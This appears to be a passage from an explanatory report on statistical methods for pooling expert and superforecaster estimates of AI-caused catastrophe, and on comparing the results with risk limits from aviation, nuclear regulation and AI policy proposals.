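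The pooled probability is now lower than either forecast, which can be right. If two detectives with separate evidence each think a suspect is probably innocent, their combined evidence may make innocence more likely than either thought. Whether it does depends on what they would have believed without the evidence.

Raising the odds to a power moves the forecast away from 50%, which is appropriate only if the forecasters would have started at 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden instead move the average away from a known base rate. In their example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. These predictions average 1.33%, which is 1.67 percentage points below the base rate. With three forecasts, that distance is multiplied by a factor d of 1.415, so the extremised prediction is 3 − 1.415 × 1.67 = 0.64%.

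Analysts can use the same idea with log-odds. If m is the average log-odds and b is the log-odds of the base rate, the pooled log-odds are:

b + d(m − b)

With d = 2 and two forecasters, this is the correct rule for completely independent evidence, provided that both forecasters are well calibrated and started from the base rate. These are the results for the forecasts of 0.38% and 3%:

| Base rate | Pool with d = 1.29 | Pool with d = 2 (independent evidence) |
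|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29% | 0.012% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 4.1% | 54% |

The same two forecasts can support very different combined probabilities, depending on how likely extinction seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. If it seemed 50% likely, both forecasters have found strong reasons for reassurance, and the combined probability can be 0.012%. It can be 54%, higher than either forecast, if extinction started at one in ten thousand, because both forecasters have then found strong reasons for alarm. There is no agreed base rate for extinction caused by AI, and the rates suggested by different reference classes for unprecedented events can differ by factors of thousands.

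The base rate matters even for ordinary events. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an event with a base rate of 80% (odds of 4), for which two experts with independent evidence both report odds of 8. Multiplying their odds gives 64, or 98.5%, but this counts the base rate twice. Dividing by the base-rate odds gives the correct odds of 64/4 = 16, or 94.1%.

Another reason not to extremise the XPT's forecasts is that the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments, so they shared much of their information. Satopää and colleagues report that extremising generally improved average forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, but that teams of superforecasters often needed little or none. They attribute this to the teams' extensive knowledge and shared information. Their model also assumes that experts are well calibrated, which nobody can check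 for forecasts of extinction.

Neyman and Roughgarden designed their factor for averages of quantities such as economic growth, and their proof does not cover averages of log-odds. Applying their formula directly to the probabilities, with a base rate of 50%, would give 1.69% − 0.29 × 48.31%, or about −12%, which is impossible.

### Weighting the forecasters

An analyst who trusts some forecasters more than others can give them larger weights. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the weighted versions of the mean and the geometric mean are:

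Weighted mean: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ  
Weighted geometric mean: pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The weighted arithmetic mean is exact if each weight is the probability that that forecaster is the one who is right. In the weighted geometric mean, a larger weight gives a forecaster's evidence more influence.

Pooling forecasters individually can also weight groups by accident, because larger groups count for more. About 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the XPT's questions on AI, so the superforecasters would get about three-quarters of the total weight. Changing from equal weights to 3/4 and 1/4 on the two medians lowers the mean from 1.69% to 1.04% and the geometric mean from 1.07% to 0.64%. These weights reflect how many people the organisers happened to recruit, which is not a good reason to change the estimate.

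Past performance would be a better reason to give some experts more weight than others. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, the experts give a range of values and say how likely the true value is to fall within it. The analyst scores how well these probabilities match how often the true values fall within the ranges (calibration). The analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are, since an expert could always be right by giving enormous ranges. Experts who do well on both get large weights, and those with very poor calibration can get none.

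The method needs seed questions that resemble the real one. An expert on dams can be tested on other dams, but there are no other singularities to ask about. The XPT's resolved questions are the nearest substitute, but they don't clearly show how to weight experts against superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which would justify roughly equal weights. Using only the AI questions would favour the experts, while using only the climate technology questions would favour the superforecasters.

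Computers can learn weights from a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for AI models, fitting the weights in both kinds of pool to past forecasts. Forecasters of extinction will never have such a record. If humanity survives until 2100, the person who said 0.38% will have given survival a probability of 99.62%, and the person who said 3% will have given it 97%. Someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right should then weight them 50.7% and 49.3%.

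Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's answers, are available immediately. Using them as weights can change the result greatly. If an analyst kept only the top fifth of each XPT group by reciprocal score, the two medians would be 0.088% and 0.24%, and their geometric mean would be about 0.15% instead of 1.07%. But nobody knows whether skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away, so the analyst would have no evidence for such a large change.

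### Tests on Metaculus questions

For ordinary events, analysts can test the pooling rules against outcomes. One test used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and took the extremising factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's formula. The Brier scores below count only the error in the probability of "yes", so they are half as large as under the two-outcome definition. Lower scores are better.

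| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Geometric mean, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The geometric mean beat the mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean. The best results came from using the true base rate (36% of these questions resolved "yes"), but forecasters could not have known that exact figure in advance.

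Extremising too much made the forecasts worse. In a similar test on 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged but gave a worse logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Extremising helps less when forecasters are well calibrated, so part of its benefit may be specific to Metaculus, whose users seem to have been underconfident in the site's early years.

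These tests offer little guidance on pooling forecasts of extinction. The data covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so a forecast of 0.38% would fall outside that range. The base rate of 36% was fairly stable across hundreds of questions, but extinction has no such rate. The questions typically had dozens of forecasters, and a rule that works for a crowd that size may not work for two groups that disagree by a factor of eight.

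### Correlated forecasters

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors that forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of v (a measure of its typical size, squared) and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then:

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent forecasters r is 0, and the variance is v/n. The effective size of a correlated panel is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally reliable:

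effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's forecasting errors. The correlation of 0.77 that it found for AI models came from three older ones, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 Metaculus questions. These are the effective sizes of different panels:

| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
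| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 88 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the XPT's 88 superforecasters would provide about as much information as three independent forecasters, and so would its 30 AI experts. The true correlation among their extinction forecasts is unknown and could well be higher than 0.3 after months of discussion.

The formula also leaves out any bias that the whole panel shares. All three AI models in the Metaculus study overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, even if each model were asked a thousand times.

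To measure how much a dissimilar forecaster adds, Aitchison and colleagues removed models one at a time from their best combination and chose the best team without each one. Their scale gives 100 points for perfect forecasts and 0 for always answering 50%. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The study covered only 113 questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

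### Publishing a pooled forecast

Since pooling rules can give such different results, an analyst should publish the individual forecasts, or at least their range and quartiles, alongside any pooled figure. Readers who disagree with the analyst's rule can then apply another. The analyst should also give the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, and explain which one they prefer and why. Choosing the rule before seeing the forecasts would prevent the analyst from picking the one that gives the answer they wanted.

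For the XPT's two figures, this would mean reporting a range from 0.38% to 3%, a mean of 1.69% and a geometric mean of 1.07%, with no extremising. An analyst could reasonably prefer the mean, because the disagreement seems to come more from incompatible views of the world than from each group having different parts of the evidence. The two groups had months to exchange evidence and still disagreed, and the 2023 collaboration traced much of a similar dispute to different starting points. But equal weights would then imply that each view is equally likely to be true, and the analyst should state and defend that judgement.

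Someone deciding on a precaution can also check whether the choice of pooling rule affects the decision. If the precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%, it is justified under both the mean and the geometric mean, but not under the extremised figure of 0.29%. If it is worthwhile only above 1.5%, it is justified only under the mean, so the decision depends on why the forecasters disagree.

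## From separate forecasts to a risk framework

A pooled forecast gives the probability of one event, but AI could do harm in many ways. To combine these risks, an analyst first specifies each event and its date, pools the forecasts for each event, and combines the probabilities of different events. The analyst then accounts for the harm each event would do, compares the result with a limit, and revises it as evidence arrives. These steps follow a definition of risk that the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, they described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

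### Fixing the event

Definitions come first because an error there affects every later step. Three of the projects that forecast harm from AI count an event if it causes either enough deaths or enough financial damage, but they pair the two very differently:

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| One of AIRO's thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
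| Top level of the Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest ratio is 20,000 times the lowest. Only AIRO presents its two amounts as equivalent, so only its ratio, $2.2 million, expresses how much damage should count as one death. LEAP's pair seems to be just separate ways for an event to be serious. Saeri and colleagues give the Delphi study's pair as examples and warn that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

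Suppose a software failure costs $150 billion and kills nobody, while a poisoned water supply kills 200,000 people and costs $20 billion. Only the software failure meets the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, and only the poisoning meets AIRO's. Valuing each death at $2.2 million brings the poisoning's total harm to about $460 billion, three times that of the software failure.

AIRO's smaller thresholds also apply to cumulative harm, whereas LEAP's question is about a single event. Under AIRO's approach, ten incidents that each killed 10,000 people would together reach 100,000 deaths.

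These differences help explain why the Delphi panel's estimates for 2030 were 10% or more for most of its risks while LEAP's was 0.3%, though they may not explain the whole gap. A catastrophe in LEAP has to kill about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion is enough, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina and equivalent to about 45,000 deaths at AIRO's rate. The Delphi panel also assumed that nobody would add new measures against AI risks, while LEAP's experts could allow for any precautions they expected. Someone could accept both LEAP's 0.3% and the Delphi panel's highest estimate, 21.5%, if they believed that about one in seventy of the Delphi study's smaller catastrophes would grow to kill a tenth of humanity.

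Analysts should check that forecasts concern the same event before pooling them. The forecasts of 21.5% and 0.3% concern different events, so their mean, 10.9%, does not estimate the probability of either one.

### Joining different causes

The XPT's superforecasters estimated several causes of catastrophe separately and then the total. Hadshar gives their medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
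|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| All causes, asked directly | 9.05% | 1% |

Adding the probabilities counts a century with two catastrophes twice. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.0213) × (1 − 0.018) × (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 7.8%

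The superforecasters' direct answer was 9.05%. Links between the four causes cannot explain the difference, because the chance of at least one event must lie between the largest separate chance, 4%, and the sum of all four, 7.98%. A single person who gave all these answers consistently must have had other causes in mind, such as a conventional war or a technology nobody has invented yet. An additional independent risk of about 1.4% would close the gap.

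However, a group's medians need not be consistent with one another. The biological figure is also less comparable than the others. The organisers left the biological question out of the tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They asked about engineered and natural diseases in a later survey, and the 1.8% is the sum of the two medians.

The gap is much wider for extinction, where the four causes account for less than half of the total. Superforecasters may have thought that unforeseen dangers made up most of the risk, or the percentage format may have inflated their answer. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in risk estimates for unforeseen dangers. The superforecasters' answers imply a buffer of about 1 percentage point for catastrophe and 0.5 for extinction.

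Overlap between categories causes the opposite error, double counting. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting epidemic could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of LEAP's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that the traditional dangers would remain large by themselves. An analyst can avoid counting the same event twice by using mutually exclusive categories, such as epidemics in which AI played an essential part, epidemics in which it did not, and AI catastrophes without an epidemic.

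The Delphi study's categories overlap, and MIT Sloan repeats the researchers' warning against combining them. Under the same limits as before, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%, since the separate figures add up to far more than 100%.

Risks can also share a cause without overlapping. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) says AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers and how they interact. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, thought certain AI abilities would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely.

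To see the effect of a shared cause, suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid AI progress. LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, which gives a weighted average of 4%. Suppose also that the risk of a separate biological catastrophe is 6% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, which gives a weighted average of 2.25%.

| | Treated as independent | With the shared cause |
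|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 6.16% | 6.09% |
| Both | 0.09% | 0.17% |

The shared cause hardly affects the chance of at least one catastrophe but almost doubles the chance of both. If rapid progress itself increases both risks, a policy that prevented it would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 6% to 3%.

### Weighting the scenarios

Averages like these use the law of total probability, which weights the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario. With only two scenarios, and w as the chance of rapid progress:

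overall risk = w × (risk if rapid) + (1 − w) × (risk if slow)

LEAP published medians for all three risks, so an analyst can solve for w:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow | Rapid | Overall | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

For 2050, w is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 25%. Both scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so w should be the same in every row.

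The mismatch arises partly because the calculation leaves out a middle scenario. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance, slow progress 30% and something in between 50%. The overall figures then fit if the risk in the middle scenario is 0.15% by 2030, 1.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100. All three lie between the slow and rapid estimates, so one set of weights can fit every date, though many other sets would fit too. If the middle scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one, the chance of rapid progress can't be above 24%, the lowest figure in the last column.

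The other reason is that medians need not add up, which may also have affected the superforecasters' estimates of Carlsmith's six steps. Here are three invented forecasters, each of them consistent:

| | Slow | Rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Third | 3% | 20% | 50% | 11.5% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 2.8% |

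The median risk estimates imply a 10% chance of rapid progress, but the median forecaster gave it 50%. Using that 50% to weight the median risks would give an overall risk of 6%, more than twice the true median. Doing the calculation for each person before pooling the results avoids this error. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk before taking the median.

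LEAP's implied weights are therefore a poor measure of what its experts believe about AI progress. But readers with a different view of progress can still use the conditional estimates. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 60% chance and slow progress 40% would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%.

### Attaching the harm

The simplest measure that includes harm is the expected loss. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI, would limit it with a "risk budget" divided among the parts of an AI system. LEAP's forecast of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 amounts to at least 0.02 × 800 million = 16 million expected deaths.

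The expected loss often depends mostly on the worst outcome. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is about 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Their forecasts also imply a 1.75% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, which adds 14 million expected deaths if it kills only 800 million people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. Extinction therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the expected deaths but less than a fifth of the total probability of catastrophe.

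For harms that can happen repeatedly, *Dark Speculation* (2025) models the number of events and the size of each loss separately, then adds up the losses. If AI causes a major accident once every five years on average, and the average accident costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. But the average doesn't show how bad the worst accidents would be, which depends on how the losses are distributed. The simplest case in *Dark Speculation* is an exponential distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than z billion dollars is e^(−z/50). A power law with the same average could instead put that chance at (16.7/z)^1.5 for values of z above 16.7.

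| Chance that an accident costs more than | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 465 |

The two would be hard to distinguish using a few years of data on ordinary accidents, but the probabilities they give for a trillion-dollar loss differ by a factor of about a million.

These are two points on an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. LEAP's experts supplied two points on another such curve, for the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Their median forecast is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A bank could use the upper figure to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

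An exceedance curve also shows the difference between a risk of extinction and a smaller risk with the same expected toll. For example, a 10% chance of losing 8 million people and a 0.01% chance of losing all 8 billion both have an expected toll of 800,000 deaths.

| Chance of more than | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 million deaths | 0% | 0.01% |
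| 1 billion deaths | 0% | 0.01% |

Survivors of the first disaster could rebuild and learn from their mistakes. The second would leave no survivors and no later generations, and a count of deaths among people alive today omits those generations. A government may reasonably spend more on preventing the second disaster, though it could not justify doing so from the averages alone.

Some risk measures from finance focus on the worst cases, but the measure has to suit the problem. "Value at risk" is the loss that outcomes have only a given small probability of exceeding. With that probability set at one in a thousand, the value at risk for the second risk above is zero, because extinction is less likely than that. "Expected shortfall" is the average loss across the worst cases, which for the worst one in a thousand is 800 million deaths. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems,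 recommends such measures only when analysts can defend their whole distribution of losses.

Otherwise, *R-BED* recommends stress scenarios, which test whether an organisation could withstand a specified severe but plausible disaster, without requiring an estimate of its probability. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. Such an exercise would help with disasters that insurers and governments would survive. It would be less useful for extinction, because the size of the loss is already clear and the probability is hard to estimate.

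*R-BED* calls the part of the loss that AI adds "incremental loss". It can be negative, for instance if AI helped to stop more epidemics than it caused.

### Limits in other industries and for AI

Once an analyst has estimates of probability and harm, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. Aviation and nuclear regulators already have such limits, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. The table compares them with two proposals for AI:

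| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| AI (Russell) | Human extinction | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, presumably per year |
| AI (AI Futures Project's example) | Existential catastrophe | 1% per company per month |

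A common rule in safety engineering is that operators should reduce a risk that falls between the two nuclear limits until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. The aviation limit is set per flight hour, so it would allow more crashes if people flew more. If airliners flew 100 million hours in a year, a type of failure exactly at the limit would happen about once every ten years. AI has no equally obvious unit, and a limit for each company or model would let the total risk grow as companies or models were added.

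Russell derived his limit from nuclear safety. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times stricter. Even so, his limit would allow more expected deaths than the nuclear one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, the nuclear limit would allow an expected 0.001 deaths a year, while the strictest extinction limit in his range, one in a billion, would allow about eight.

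The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, proposed a much looser limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a monthly limit into a yearly probability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If four companies each ran the maximum risk independently, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 38%.

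This limit makes sense only when compared with the project's estimate of the risk at full speed. In its worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if companies move at full speed and take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. That is an average hazard of 7.7% a month, so a 1% limit would be a large improvement. The aviation limit, in contrast, is set at a level of risk that society is willing to accept indefinitely.

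A monthly limit on risk also needs a time limit, because a 1% risk every month for 30 months adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe. Gan therefore combines a monthly limit with a deadline of 30 months, 12 more than development would take at full speed. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Making it safe enough would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to the task. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, this would take 34 months, and the company could not meet both the limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a government could promise both and later have to break one.

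AI companies mostly define their risk limits by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm. Once a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon, the company has to add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that such limits often ignore circumstances outside the model, such as how many people would try to misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

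Some developers compare a new model's risk with that of earlier or competing models, which can let total risk rise unnoticed. If a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original without any developer breaking the rule.

Numerical limits are easier to enforce where engineers can calculate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the nuclear industry's calculations to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. AI has no equivalent yet, so an estimate just below a limit is weak evidence that the true risk is below it. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore add a safety margin. For example, if the limit is 1% and the true risk could be three times the estimate, the estimate should be 0.33% or less. Regulators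 can also require specific protections whatever the estimated probability, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that all five industries it examined combine such requirements with probabilistic assessment.

The MIT website for the Delphi study says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That is about 2.1% a year, or about 210 times the level that UK nuclear regulators consider unacceptable. But the nuclear limit concerns deaths, and the Delphi study's catastrophe could be purely financial, so the comparison again depends on the definitions.

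### Decisions that survive disagreement

An analyst can now compare the forecasts with the proposed limits to see which disagreements affect a decision. Here, the choice of limit matters more than the choice of forecaster. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is about 0.005% a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 0.04%. These are roughly 4,900 and 39,000 times the looser of Russell's limits. Even the lowest estimate of existential catastrophe in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.0001% by 2100, is slightly above that limit when spread the same way. But both XPT averages are far below the yearly risk that the AI Futures Project's limit would allow a single company to impose, although the risk in particular years could be much higher than the average.

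Costs and benefits allow a finer test. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by a tenth. The table counts 800 million deaths for each catastrophe and values each at AIRO's $2.2 million:

| Forecast for 2050 | Expected deaths prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: 0.73% | 584,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| LEAP experts: 2% | 1.6 million | $3.5 trillion |
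| AIRO: 6% | 4.8 million | $10.6 trillion |

A measure costing $500 billion is worthwhile under all three forecasts, while one costing $5 trillion is worthwhile only under AIRO's. The analyst should vary the other assumptions too. If the measure cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the $500 billion measure would also be worthwhile only under AIRO's forecast. At $100,000 per death, the ratio implied by the Delphi study's thresholds, even a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would not be worthwhile under any of the three. The costs should include any benefits of AI that the measure delays.

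This resembles "robust decision making", a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option across many possible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI. They can show that a choice works well across the futures an analyst has included, but the real future may not be among them.

### Revising the estimate

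An analyst who keeps the steps separate can revise one without redoing the others. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly AIRO forecasts could supply new probabilities while the harms and limits stay the same. But a new definition of catastrophe would require new forecasts.

Some revisions are simple arithmetic. If the world reaches the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe, the part of LEAP's 5% forecast for 2100 that covered the years up to then no longer applies. The remaining risk is:

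(5% − 0.3%) / (1 − 0.3%) = 4.7%

By then people will also know how fast AI has progressed. The same calculation gives a remaining risk of 1.9% if progress was slow and 9.1% if it was rapid. Four safe years alone would hardly change the estimate, but learning whether progress was slow or rapid could nearly double it or cut it by more than half.
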